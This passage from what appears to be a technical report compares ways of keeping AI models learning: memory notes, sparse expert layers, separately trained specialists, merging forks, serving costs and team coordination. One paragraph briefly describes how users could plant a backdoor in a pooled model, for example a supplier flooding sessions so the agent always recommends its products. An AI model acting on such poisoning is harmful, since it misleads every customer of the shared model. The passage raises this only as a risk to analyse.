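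JitRL, the method that stores past attempts, achieved about 84% of the improvement from reinforcement learning at 2% of the cost. This is strong evidence that notes can replace many updates, at least for operating websites. The remaining 16% might be hard to write down, or a better memory system might recover some of it.

Plain context also becomes expensive as it grows. If each job adds the same amount of text to the history and the agent rereads all of it before the next job, the total reading grows with the square of the number of jobs. Training on a text takes about three times as much compute as reading it. With *p* training passes over each job's text, the two approaches use equal compute after about 6*p* jobs:

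rereading = *n*²/2 and training = 3*pn*, so they are equal when *n* = 6*p*

With a single pass, training becomes cheaper than rereading after six jobs. If the model needs 64 versions of every lesson, as in Lin and colleagues' experiments with sparse memory, it takes 384 jobs. At 10,000 tokens per job, the history would be 3.8 million tokens long, more than the million or so that Lambert gives for the largest context windows of 2025. This simple calculation leaves out replay and testing, which make training more expensive, and stored computations, which let a provider avoid much of the rereading. Retrieving only the relevant notes saves even more, but the agent may miss something.

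### Notes first, weights later

An agent can do both. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, propose a system with three parts:

- a core model, which holds general knowledge and skills in its weights;
- a working memory, which holds whatever the current task needs;
- a long-term memory, which stores facts and experiences between tasks.

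While working, the agent retrieves relevant memories and decides what to save. Between tasks, and only after it has gathered enough experience, it replays its memories and trains the core model on them. It can then compress or delete some of what it has stored.

Dorovatas and colleagues argue that neither learning in context nor updating the weights is enough alone. Long contexts take a lot of compute and make models less reliable, and a model with frozen weights can't adapt to a fundamental change in its environment. Frequent weight updates cause forgetting, and each one needs careful tuning. Their system makes new material available immediately as notes, so a developer can update the weights less often and with more preparation. The developer also has time to combine lessons from different fields, which makes replay work better, and to test the result.

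A written note is easier to delete than a lesson in the weights, and it can also be moved to a different model. However, weights store information more compactly and generalise from it better.

The proposal includes no experiments and does not specify how the agent should decide what to save, forget or train on. Asawa's forecaster shows how hard such decisions can be. Asawa favours training models from the start to keep updating their weights, instead of adding memory to a finished model, but this approach is also untested.

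The modules in modular memory belong to one agent with one core model, which could be as general as its developer wants, so the design does not require modular services. If the system works, it weakens premise 3, because most lessons would never need an immediate update and the rest could wait for a large, efficient one.

### One generalist against a set of specialists

None of these benchmarks compares a continually updated general model with several updated specialists. Backward and forward transfer only compare a model with its own earlier scores. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) uses a more relevant version of forward transfer. This version takes a model's score on each task just after the model learns it and subtracts the score of a separate model that learned only that task. On a series of tasks with small photographs, the paper's method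 beat the separate models by an average of 6.1 points. An older method, EWC, which protects weights that matter for earlier tasks, did no better than the separate models.

This measure counts what the general model gains from sharing between tasks but ignores what it forgets later. Suppose the three specialists in the invented example score 80% on tax, 79% on insurance and 77% on chemistry. When tested just after training on each subject, the general model is 3 points ahead on insurance and 2 behind on chemistry, so this version of forward transfer is slightly positive. By the end of training, it is 14 points behind on tax, 1 behind on insurance and 2 behind on chemistry, an average gap of almost 6 points. A fair test would report these final differences and give both sides the same total compute.

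*Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) comes close to such a test. It trains one model on all subjects, copies it, and trains each copy on one group of related texts. It then works out how much more data a single model would need to perform as well as the copies. But the comparison covers only the initial training, with no later updates that could cause the single model or the copies to forget.

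*KALAVAI* (2026) compares specialists with a single model trained on all their subjects. When the models had 1 billion weights, the single model averaged 49.3% on general tests and the individual specialists between 49.1% and 49.6%, a difference too small to favour either side. In a test with a smaller model, each specialist improved in its own field but became worse than the original model in the other two, so sending a question to the wrong specialist would tend to produce a worse answer than using the original model.

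*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) makes the clearest claim that modular training costs less. If each field has its own expert, the total training cost grows in proportion to the number of fields added. If a single model is retrained on everything after each addition, the total grows with the square of that number. But the total also grows only in proportion when a single model is updated with a fixed share of replayed old data, so specialists should be compared with this cheaper method. The modular system also costs more to run as experts are added, and improving their shared base model currently requires retraining all of them.

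## Sparse expert layers and specialists trained apart

Premise 4 is that a specialist avoids the cost of updating a general model and does its own work equally well. Whether this is true depends partly on how separate the specialist is. An "expert" may be a block of weights inside a general model, a module that one team trains alone and joins to others later, or a complete model that runs on its own.

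### How a sparse expert layer works

In each layer of an ordinary language model, every token passes through the same feedforward part. A sparse expert layer replaces it with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, set out the standard calculation:

1. The router multiplies *x*, the list of numbers that represents the token, by a small matrix of its own weights. This gives every expert a score.
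2. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. It chooses the *k* experts with the highest probabilities.
4. The layer runs only those experts, multiplies each one's output by its probability, and adds up the results.

Suppose a layer has four experts, the router gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and *k* is 2. If *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the first two experts, then:

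output = 0.5 × *E*₁(*x*) + 0.3 × *E*₂(*x*)

The layer doesn't run the other two experts for this token, and during training the token doesn't update their weights. The next token may go to a different pair, and each layer selects experts separately.

EMO, the open model that Wang and colleagues trained, has 128 experts in each layer and activates eight for each token. All 14 billion of its weights take up memory, but only about 1 billion are active at a time.

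Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few favourite experts. Developers often prevent this by adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = *n* × sum over all *n* experts of (share of tokens sent to the expert × its average probability)

With 100 experts and one choice per token, the penalty is 1 if the router spreads the tokens evenly and 100 if it confidently sends them all to one expert. The penalty keeps all the experts in use, but it does not encourage any of them to cover a recognisable subject.

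### What experts specialise in

Experts in a standard sparse model mostly divide the work by type of word rather than by subjects like law or chemistry. Wang and colleagues grouped the opening tokens of 12,000 documents by the experts that processed them. In a standard sparse model, the groups were types of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. A single document's tokens were scattered over many groups, since a legal contract and a recipe both contain prepositions.

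Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found specialisation by subject at a finer level, among the neurons within each expert. Each neuron makes a small contribution to its expert's output. They ran chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code through six open models and identified the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most to each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples of different kinds and about 6% expected by chance.

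The neurons that only one kind of text relied on were also clustered. On average, 13% to 23% of the experts held 66% to 83% of them. But those experts also contain neurons for other kinds of text, so a developer cannot extract a medical model by keeping only the "medical experts". English is especially hard to separate. *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) reports that English text was spread across too many experts for the researchers to isolate any as specific to English.

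Wang and colleagues tested models on exam questions, keeping only the most relevant experts for each subject. The standard model lost about 10 percentage points with a quarter of its experts and about 15 with an eighth. EMO lost 1 and 3 points, respectively.

The difference comes from how EMO is trained. Most documents are about one subject, so the training program averages the router's probabilities over each document and selects the experts with the highest averages. Every token in the document must then use experts from this pool. The pool's size varies at random, which prepares the model to run with subsets of different sizes. EMO's groups of tokens correspond to subjects such as health, American politics and film reviews.

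This separation may slightly reduce performance. The complete EMO scored slightly lower than the standard model on four of five sets of tests, including school mathematics, where it scored 12.0 and the standard model 13.9. Wang and colleagues also updated one part of EMO alone by taking out 32 experts, training them further, and putting them back. The full model improved, but not to the level that the 32 experts had reached by themselves.

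Even EMO's subsets all depend on the same attention weights, and one developer trained everything together. The experts in a standard sparse model are even less separate, since they usually cannot run alone and no outside party owns one. A sparse model with 128 experts therefore counts as one general model for the purposes of premise 4.

### Forgetting in sparse models

Sparse layers might still make a general model easier to update. If a lesson on tax changes only the experts that tax questions use, most of the model's other knowledge should survive. However, every token also passes through attention, the router, and the input and output layers, so a lesson that changes these shared parts can damage other knowledge.

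An early attempt to protect old experts shows the effect of these shared parts. In *Lifelong Language Pretraining with Distribution-Specialized Experts*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a model called Lifelong-MoE on English web pages, other languages, and then conversations. Each time the data changed, they added experts, going from 16 per layer to 28 and then 32, and froze the old experts along with their part of the router. They also added a penalty to discourage the model's answers from drifting. They kept training attention and the other shared layers.

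Freezing the experts reduced forgetting but did not prevent it. Lifelong-MoE's score on English trivia questions fell from 33.7 to 20.2 over the two changes, a loss of 40%, while an ordinary model trained with 25% replay lost 44%. The advantage was clearer in translation, where Lifelong-MoE lost 15% during the final stage and the ordinary model lost 39%.

A year later, Xu Owen He of Google DeepMind designed a layer with more than a million experts, each a single neuron. The layer selects experts by matching keys, much as the memory in sparse memory finetuning does. He suggested that a model could keep learning by adding more experts, but his experiments tested how efficiently the layer modelled language, not how well it retained what it had already learned.

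More recently, *Continual Pre-training of MoEs* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) directly compared four sparse models with an ordinary one that used about the same compute per token. Each trained on 400 billion tokens of English, then 200 billion of either German or computer code. With 40% replay, learning German raised the loss on English by 0.037 in the best sparse models and by 0.066 in the ordinary one. This means they gave the correct next English token a probability about 4% and 6% lower, respectively, than before.

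Without replay, one sparse model's loss rose by 1.055, which makes the correct token about 65% less likely. Replay therefore mattered far more than sparsity. With replay, updating the strongest sparse design gave about the same results as retraining it on all the data, using a third of the compute.

Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, found a similar pattern with much smaller updates. They compared a sparse model with 500 million active weights to an ordinary one with 1 billion, chosen because the two had similar losses at the start. They then trained each one separately on 500 million tokens of books, mathematics, code or German. Both improved about equally on the new material, but the ordinary model forgot 21% more. A new design that also divides up the attention weights forgot 3% less than the standard sparse model. Replacing a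 quarter of the new data with old data reduced forgetting by about 70% in all three models.

Thérien and colleagues think sparse models probably forget less in these tests because they store more weights than ordinary models that use the same compute. That would fit the earlier evidence that larger models sometimes forget less. The advantage may therefore not come from the router.

Sparse models may forget as much as they do because the router sends very different tokens to the same expert. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, trace this to attention. Attention has several "heads", which pick up different features of the text, and the layer merges their results into one list of numbers before the router sees it. The router has to make a single choice for the whole combination. The researchers measured how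 mixed an expert's work is with this formula:

effective number of combinations = 1 / (sum of the squared shares of each combination)

An expert that receives four combinations equally often has an effective number of combinations of 1/(4 × 0.25²) = 4. If one combination makes up 97% of what it receives and three others 1% each, the number is about 1.06. The more combinations an expert received from an old task, the more its performance on that task tended to suffer from later training.

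The researchers then gave each head its own router and experts. In a model with 0.6 billion weights that learned eight tasks in a row, the average loss on earlier tasks fell from 11.2 to 4.5 points. In a model with 8 billion weights it fell only from 5.5 to 5.1, so the change may help little in large models.

The router can also forget. *MoB* (2025) points out that learning a second task changes the router's weights too, so it may then send questions about the first task to the wrong expert, leaving the relevant knowledge intact but unused. *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tested a single router that grew with each of 100 tasks, and the model performed far worse than with a separate router for each task.

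But stricter separation, like other forms of isolation, lets little knowledge pass between tasks. To avoid this, *CP-MoE* (Liu and Nguyen, 2026) first stores a new task in a temporary expert, which then guides how the permanent ones change. *LEGO* adds new experts and steers new material towards them while holding the old experts close to their previous state.

Andrea Gesmundo and Jeff Dean of Google went furthest towards isolating tasks from one another. Their system, described in 2022, learned 69 image-classification tasks. To add a task, it starts from a model for an existing one and searches for a good variant, reusing some layers unchanged and making trainable copies of others. Layers that an old task depends on stay frozen, so learning a new task cannot alter the old one's answers. The name of the task determines which layers to use, so there is no learned router that could start sending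 old tasks to the wrong layers.

This system prevents forgetting without splitting into separate models, since tasks can share most of their layers. But someone has to specify which task each request belongs to, which is easy for labelled image tests and hard for an open-ended conversation. An old task also gains nothing from later training unless the system builds a new version for that task.

### Experts trained apart and joined later

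Developers can also train experts separately from the start. In Branch-Train-Merge, a method from 2022, the developer copies one trained language model into several branches and trains each on different data, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). The branches need not exchange anything during training. To answer a question, the system can run several branches and average their predictions, giving more weight to those that better predict the question's text.

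Suppose a legal branch gets a weight of 0.8 and two others get 0.1 each. If the three branches assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3 to a particular next word, the combined probability is 0.48 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.53. A developer can replace or remove any branch without affecting the others, and joining them takes no training, but each answer requires running several complete models.

Branch-Train-MiX (2024) combines the branches into one sparse model. It uses their feedforward parts as experts, averages their other weights, and trains the whole model on the combined data. Joining the branches therefore requires another training run, with everyone's data in one place. That run changes all the experts together, so they are no longer independent. *Flexible and Effective Mixing of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a related method that could often combine ready-made models without training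 a router, though some training helped with mathematics.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, wanted to let organisations contribute to one model without giving up their data. A hospital or newspaper might have useful text that it cannot share. The researchers simulated this with seven collections, including news, code and academic papers, and a public model with 7 billion weights. Each data owner follows the same procedure:

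1. Copy the public model's feedforward parts to create a new expert beside the original one.
2. Freeze the original expert and the attention weights, and train only the new expert and its entry in the router on the private data.
3. Hand over the new expert and its router entry, but not the data.

A router entry is a row of numbers that determines which tokens the router sends to an expert. It starts as a numerical summary of the owner's documents. The developer joins the experts by stacking their rows, and removes an expert by deleting it and its row. The frozen public expert keeps the others compatible because each was trained to work alongside it. An optional last step trains the router on public text that resembles the private data.

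Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on other work. FlexOlmo therefore lets owners withdraw their experts, which a jointly trained model usually does not allow. But sharing the weights reveals a little of the training data. In one test, the researchers recovered 0.7% of a sample of mathematical documents from the combined model, compared with 0.1% from a public model that had not been trained on that collection.

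Shi and colleagues also compared separate and joint training with four collections. FlexOlmo, which was trained separately, averaged 47.8 over 24 tasks. A sparse model trained jointly with the same compute scored 46.3, but it saw only half the data because joint training took about twice as much compute per token. With twice the compute and all the data, it scored 51.5. Separate training thus did about as well as joint training with the same compute, but worse with the same data.

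In a larger test, a version of FlexOlmo with three active experts scored 52.8, while an ordinary model trained with the same amount of compute scored 49.8. But FlexOlmo used 2.5 times as much compute to answer, which may account for part of its lead.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* extends this approach to the later stages of training, in which models learn to follow instructions and use tools. Its system, BAR, adds experts in mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a general model with 7 billion weights. With all the shared layers frozen, as in FlexOlmo, a tool-use expert could not learn the special tokens for calling a tool, and reinforcement learning in mathematics made no progress. BAR therefore lets each expert change some shared layers, then averages the experts' versions of those layers and trains a router on 5% of the instruction data.

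The researchers upgraded the code expert by replacing it with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning. The combined model's code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other score changed by more than 2 points. The upgrade required retraining only the code expert and the router.

BAR averaged 49.1 across seven kinds of ability, compared with 45.3 for one model trained on each new subject in turn and 50.5 for the most thorough form of retraining on everything. The comparison does not control for compute, and BAR has five sets of feedforward weights while the retrained model has one. BAR also needs at least four of its five experts active to do well.

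| System | What the parts share | What can change alone | What joining costs | Average score, and that of joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-Merge | Starting weights | Any branch | No training, but several full models run for each answer | 43.4, against 46.3 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | Starting weights, then all layers except the experts | Branches, but only before joining | Training the whole model on all the data | 40.0, against 46.3 (final training used only public data) |
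| FlexOlmo | Frozen public model | Any added expert | Nothing, or brief router training | 47.8, against 46.3 at equal compute and 51.5 at twice the compute |
| BAR | Frozen general expert and averaged shared layers | Any added expert, followed by router training | Averaging and brief router training | 49.1, against 50.5 (compute not equalised) |

The scores in the first three rows come from Shi and colleagues' tests, and the scores in the last row come from different tests. Branch-Train-MiX did better in the BAR paper's comparison, where it averaged 46.7, so its low score here partly reflects the restriction to public data.

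Training experts separately also does not remove the need for replay. When the BAR researchers trained the mathematics expert on mathematical instructions alone, its average score across all abilities fell to 25.8, from the original model's 31.3. When they mixed in general instructions, the average rose to 36.8, and the mathematics score also rose, from 33.6 to 41.9. A specialist can do without most other subjects, but it still needs some general abilities, such as understanding what the user has asked, and an update can damage those too.

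### Specialists that run alone

A firm that only needs mathematics might have no reason to combine its expert with other models. BAR's experts can be compared with general models that the researchers trained on the same subjects. The table gives each expert's score in its own field beside the scores of two general models. One went through every stage of training again on the new data, while the other went through only the final stages, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

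| Field | Specialist | General model, all stages | General model, final stages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.8 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| Code | 50.4 | 59.6 | 43.6 |
| Tool use | 46.4 | 45.9 | 45.3 |
| Safety | 94.6 | 90.4 | 92.8 |

The specialists roughly matched the better general model in mathematics and tool use, beat it in safety, and fell well behind in code. Unlike the safety specialist, the general models were later trained in mathematics and code, which may have weakened what they had learned about safety. Bell and colleagues argue that one model for everything averages out important details of particular fields, a view that fits the safety result but not the code result.

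Each of these specialists had more weights than either general model, because it contained the frozen general expert as well as its own. The specialists were also much weaker outside their fields. The mathematics specialist scored 22.1 on code, and the code specialist scored 26.9 on mathematics.

Shi and colleagues also report scores for specialists that had no second expert. The mathematics model scored 50.4 in mathematics and the code model 22.4 in code. The jointly trained sparse model scored 49.4 and 22.2 when its compute matched FlexOlmo's, and 53.4 and 27.0 with twice as much. A specialist can therefore match a general model in one field without training on the others, although the general model scored higher with a larger training budget. But the code specialist averaged 38.7 on common multiple-choice tests, down from 68.4 for the public model it started from. A firm that tested only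 coding might not notice this loss before customers did.

None of these tests involves a leading general model of 2026. All the specialists started from models with about 7 billion weights and were mostly compared with general models of similar size. The results are evidence about how to divide a fixed amount of training, but they don't show whether a small specialist can beat the best general model on the market.

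A specialist also loses its advantage as general models improve, unless its owner updates it. If it starts 10 points ahead in its field and general models gain 2 points a month there, its lead is gone after five months. Better data can quickly make a specialist obsolete. The first version of BAR's code expert scored 29.7 on code, less than either general model in the table achieved with newer data. In the earlier tests on websites, a newer general model with only a store of past experience also beat an older model trained for the task.

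The pace of progress in general models therefore affects how much specialisation is worth paying for. A company could adapt a general model to law, then to one country's law, then to one firm and one department. Each step would add useful detail, but the company would have to repeat them all when a better general model arrived. If general models improved more slowly, each specialist would stay useful for longer, and more layers of specialisation would be worth their cost.

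Repeating the training need not be expensive. Shi and colleagues trained their public model on a trillion tokens, which took 512 H100 accelerators three days. At the $4 an hour assumed earlier, that is about $147,000. Each specialist was trained on another 50 billion tokens, a twentieth as many, so training one would cost about $7,000 at the same efficiency. Rebuilding all seven on a new base would cost about $52,000, as long as their owners still had the data and could test the results.

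Those prices are low only because somebody else paid for the base. Wang and colleagues found that a general base also helps performance. Subsets of 8 or 32 experts from EMO matched or beat models of the same memory size trained from scratch.

Premise 4 is therefore mostly right about narrow updates to an existing specialist. Such an update can be cheap and can leave the specialist as good in its field as a general model of similar size. The premise is wrong if it means that specialists make the general model unnecessary, because FlexOlmo's experts, BAR's experts and the branches of Branch-Train-Merge all get most of their ability from one general model, which someone has to keep up to date.

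## What separate models lose in shared lessons, serving and coordination

Keeping specialist models separate has drawbacks, even when updating them takes few resources. Premise 5 is that the savings on updates outweigh these drawbacks.

### One model that learns every job

Copies of an AI model could share what they learn on the job in a way that human workers cannot. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel relied on this difference to argue that one AI could learn every job in the economy. He thought such an AI might quickly become superintelligent without further improvement in algorithms. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that this would take longer if efficient learning needed a lot of compute. But he also expected developers to get round inefficient learning by training on far more data than a person ever sees and then giving the result to every copy.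 Sharing the result among millions of users could justify training that would be too expensive for one.

The value of pooling depends on how often another copy learns something new. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, while the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. He suspects that improvement follows a power law in the number of copies.

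Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in copies halves what a model still has to learn. A model learning from a thousand copies then has an eighth of its lessons left to learn, and one learning from a million has a sixty-fourth. If a developer splits the million copies evenly among a thousand specialists, each specialist learns from only a thousand. If they all need the same lessons, each has eight times as many gaps as one model learning from all million copies. The split loses nothing if every field has its own lessons, because experience in one field would not have helped in the others.

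Patel gives an example of a lesson with very little value elsewhere. A biologist he met spends time deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. Training a model to do this is harder than an AI researcher they were with expected, because the answer depends partly on how a particular laboratory prepares its slides, and the next laboratory would need different training. Patel thinks most jobs are full of such details. He agrees that developers should train browser use once, centrally, for every copy.

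These two kinds of lesson could coexist in one system. Patel relays Beren Millidge's suggestion that agents might do different jobs and then bring what they learn back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches. The agents could be quite specialised, each with a general core and the knowledge its job requires.

### Lessons that owners will not share

A developer can pool lessons only from the data its customers share. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that the data needed to learn most kinds of work do not exist yet. The internet is full of computer code, which is the work itself, but for tasks such as closing a funding round or negotiating with an armed group, it mostly has advice and commentary. Better algorithms cannot make up for the missing data, so AI companies would have to deploy their models and persuade customers to share the results. This gives the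 owners of such data more bargaining power than they may realise.

Customers have good reason to refuse to let a shared model train on their data. If the model learns one manufacturer's prices or production methods, a competitor that uses the same model may be able to extract them. Removing names and figures from the training data helps only partly, since the valuable secret may be the method itself.

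Pooling also spreads deliberate sabotage. In his later predictions for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asks how a developer would stop users from planting a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers bad behaviour, in a model that learns from everyone. For example, a supplier could flood its own sessions with conversations in which the agent always recommends the supplier's products. The damage would stay with that supplier in a private fork but could reach every customer in a pooled model.

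These limits reduce what separate models lose, because a shared model has no advantage when nobody is allowed to share the lesson. They apply much less within a single company, or to a developer that pools only general skills it can inspect and test.

### Forks that diverge and merge

Herbie Bradley, who writes about AI and the economy, proposes that an AI company give every user an agent whose weights keep changing, perhaps every night. The company would regularly merge these agents into one improved model to pool what they had learned, then give users copies of it and let the copies diverge again. A large company could do the same with its departments' agents. Bradley expects privacy and security concerns to rule out merging between companies.

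The simplest way to merge *k* forks is to average their weights. If each fork has moved away from the common starting point by some change, then:

merged weights = starting weights + (sum of all the changes) / *k*

Averaging the changes from *k* forks preserves a change that every fork has made, but shrinks a change that only one fork has made to 1/*k* of its size. That leaves an eighth of the change with eight forks and almost nothing with a million. Averaging therefore works worst for the rare lessons that make it worth having many copies. A developer can add the changes instead, but then changes from different forks are more likely to interfere with each other.

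Merging works well for a few closely related forks. *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's 111-billion-weight model, describes averaging several expert models into one. Scores fell by only 1.8% on average, and the code expert's skills declined the most. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) tested models with between 1 billion and 64 billion weights and merged up to eight experts. Larger models and those that started from a stronger base merged more easily. When eight large experts were merged, the resulting model often did better on new tasks than a model trained on all the experts' tasks together.

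*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gains from merging more experts fall roughly as 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of experts merged. Experts also become harder to merge the longer they train apart. In image tests from *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), training experts for 2,048 steps instead of 256 raised their own average accuracy from 88.4% to 90.0%, but made the merged model about 3% less accurate with three common merging methods.

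Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, studied forks that had drifted much further. They trained six specialists from one model with 35 billion weights, using large amounts of supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. The specialists covered fields such as general reasoning, following instructions and business tasks with tools. The researchers then tried to combine all six in a single model of the same size:

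1. They averaged the weights of the starting model and the six specialists.
2. They selected questions that a specialist answered correctly and the starting model did not, and had the merged model write its own answers.
3. For each token, they moved the merged model's probabilities towards those of the specialist in that field.
4. They also used a frozen copy of the merged model as a teacher, which kept the new model from drifting too far.
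5. They finished with a short extra round for skills that still lagged.

| Model | Average score | Share of the specialists' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.10 | 0% |
| Average of all the weights | 70.96 | 24.1% |
| Best of three merging methods | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Best earlier method that trains on the model's own answers | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 73.57 | 97.0% |
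| Six specialists, each in its own field | 73.67 | 100% |

This extra training need not take much compute. The main stage used about 42,000 new questions, and the starting model's answers averaged about 3,000 tokens. With 3 billion active parameters and the 10*N* operations per token that learning from a teacher takes, the computation would take about three accelerator-hours under the report's earlier assumptions. Repeated questions, images, video and slow text generation would add to that, but a developer with the money for six specialists could still afford to combine them.

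Bradley is therefore right that forks can keep most of what they have learned, if the developer does more than average their weights. However, the better method needs suitable questions from every field as well as the specialists' weights. A company that owns all six specialists can easily supply those questions, but they are hard to obtain if they are six customers' confidential records.

Repeating the cycle is less well tested. *Merging Models on the Fly Without Retraining* (2025) explains that when each merge builds on the previous one, the result can depend on the order in which the forks arrive. Small losses of old abilities could also accumulate, since a nightly cycle would combine specialists 365 times a year, while Liang and colleagues did so once.

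### Why shared weights are cheap to serve

A company that does not merge its forks has to serve them separately. Reiner Pope's lecture *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026) derives the cost of that from two operations needed to produce the next token for every request in a batch. The machine reads the model's weights from memory once for the whole batch, but multiplies by them separately for each request.

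Let *B* be the number of requests in the batch, *S* the number of weights the model stores, and *N* the number it uses for each token. If the machine can do *C* multiplications and read *M* weights per second, then:

reading time = *S* / *M*

calculating time = *B* × *N* / *C*

With a small batch, most of the machine's calculating capacity sits idle while it reads. Adding another request costs almost nothing until the two times are equal, which happens when:

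*B* = (*C* / *M*) × (*S* / *N*)

Pope puts *C*/*M* at around 300 for most AI accelerators, and it has stayed fairly stable over several generations of hardware. For DeepSeek V3, a large sparse expert model, he takes *S*/*N* to be 8 because, in his account, it uses 32 of 256 experts for each token. Multiplying the two gives 2,400, which is the source of Patel's figure for the minimum efficient batch. This is only a rough estimate, because Pope also says in the same lecture that the model has 700 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active, and that ratio would make the batch about 5,700. He adds that developers generally use two or three times the calculated minimum, since real machines fall short of their peak speeds.

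Patel estimates that a lone user with a private set of weights might use compute more than 100 times less efficiently. By the same equations, a single request takes *N*/*M* seconds per token, the time needed to read the active weights. In a full batch, each token takes *N*/*C* seconds, the time needed for the calculations. The first figure is larger by a factor of *C*/*M*, or about 300. The real gap is probably smaller, because the machine must also read each user's stored context, and batching does not reduce the time that takes.

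A private copy takes up memory even when nobody is using it. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example needs 25 accelerators just to hold its weights. At $4 an hour each, keeping a private copy ready all year costs $876,000, compared with $8,300 for one update. A specialist with 8 billion weights fits on one accelerator, which costs about $35,000 a year.

Large companies can avoid much of this penalty. A firm with a thousand employees could fill a batch of 2,400 if each employee kept two or three agents writing at all times. A machine starts a new batch about every 15 to 20 milliseconds, so a batch of 2,000 produces roughly 128,000 tokens per second. Pope recalls that in 2025 Google reported hundreds of millions of tokens per second for its Gemini models. A provider with that much traffic could fill the batches of around a thousand separate models if requests were spread evenly among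 them.

Small specialists also need smaller batches. In a model that uses all its weights for every token, *S*/*N* is 1, so 300 requests are enough. Separate models are therefore expensive to serve mainly when many customers each want their own version of a very large model. They are much less expensive when one provider runs a few dozen popular specialists.

### How adapters keep the batch together

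Patel's penalty applies only if each customer's lessons require changes to all the weights. Adapters avoid it because all customers' requests can still share the base weights. *CaraServe* (2024) points out that a provider loses this advantage if it permanently merges each adapter into the base, because it then needs a full copy of the base for every customer.

In tests of *S-LoRA*, which served 2,000 adapters at once, throughput fell slightly as adapters were added, then levelled off after about a hundred because the number in use in any one batch had stopped growing. The system could keep the rest in ordinary memory.

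Smaller adapters make this easier. The serving system *Scute* handles two kinds that take a few megabytes per customer. A standard adapter needed 340 megabytes to match the accuracy of one of them. With 1,024 customers on one graphics processor, the small adapters let the system handle 1.5 times as many requests per second without unacceptable delays.

*Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that adapters still cause severe slowdowns for a provider when adapters of very different sizes share a machine or when memory runs short. Moving adapters between machines according to size and demand reduced the number of accelerators needed by up to half.

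How much an adapter can hold matters more. By the earlier estimate, a rank-256 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model could memorise 1.4 billion tokens. A firm that produces 10 million useful tokens a day would take 140 days to reach that limit, and probably longer, since it does not need the model to memorise every word. Many firms would therefore not need their own copy of a large model for private learning.

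### What economists say about specialisation

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when people could buy everything they need on the market. He answered that using the market has a cost, because someone has to find a supplier, negotiate and enforce the contract. Managing work inside a company also becomes more expensive as the company grows, so a company expands until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

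Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy applied similar reasoning to specialisation in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992). Workers become more productive when they divide a job into narrower tasks, but a larger team is harder to coordinate. A team is the best size when the gain from one more specialist equals the extra cost of coordination.

For example, suppose that *n* specialists produce a benefit of 10√*n* and cost *n* to coordinate. Net benefit is highest with 25 specialists, which produce a benefit of 50 at a cost of 25. If the cost of coordination doubles, the best number falls to about 6. So even a moderate change in coordination costs can greatly change how many specialists are worth having.

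AI may also gain less from specialisation than people do. Surgeons specialise partly because each of them has to spend years learning surgery. A developer pays to train a model once and can then copy it, so every copy can have the skills of several professions. The case for separate AI specialists has to rest on other considerations, such as forgetting, model size or access to private data.

Bradley uses Coase to predict that companies will get larger. He argues that information technology has lowered the cost of coordination inside companies even more than the cost of using markets, and he expects AI agents to continue that trend. But this is a prediction about companies, and a large company can run many separate models.

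### Measured costs of working in teams

Experiments with teams of agents give some idea of what agents lose by having to coordinate. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. In some teams the agents worked independently, while in others they debated each other, reported to a coordinator, or did both. For each task, the table shows the average success rates of a single agent and of the kind of team that did best.

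| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 56.8% | 34.6% |

The table favours teams, since it picks the best of four. Averaged over all the teams and tasks, teamwork changed performance by −0.3%.

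Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. The steps of the planning task have to happen in order. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although both were already easy to see, and used up its budget on messages. On this task, the worst kind of team did 70% worse than a single agent.

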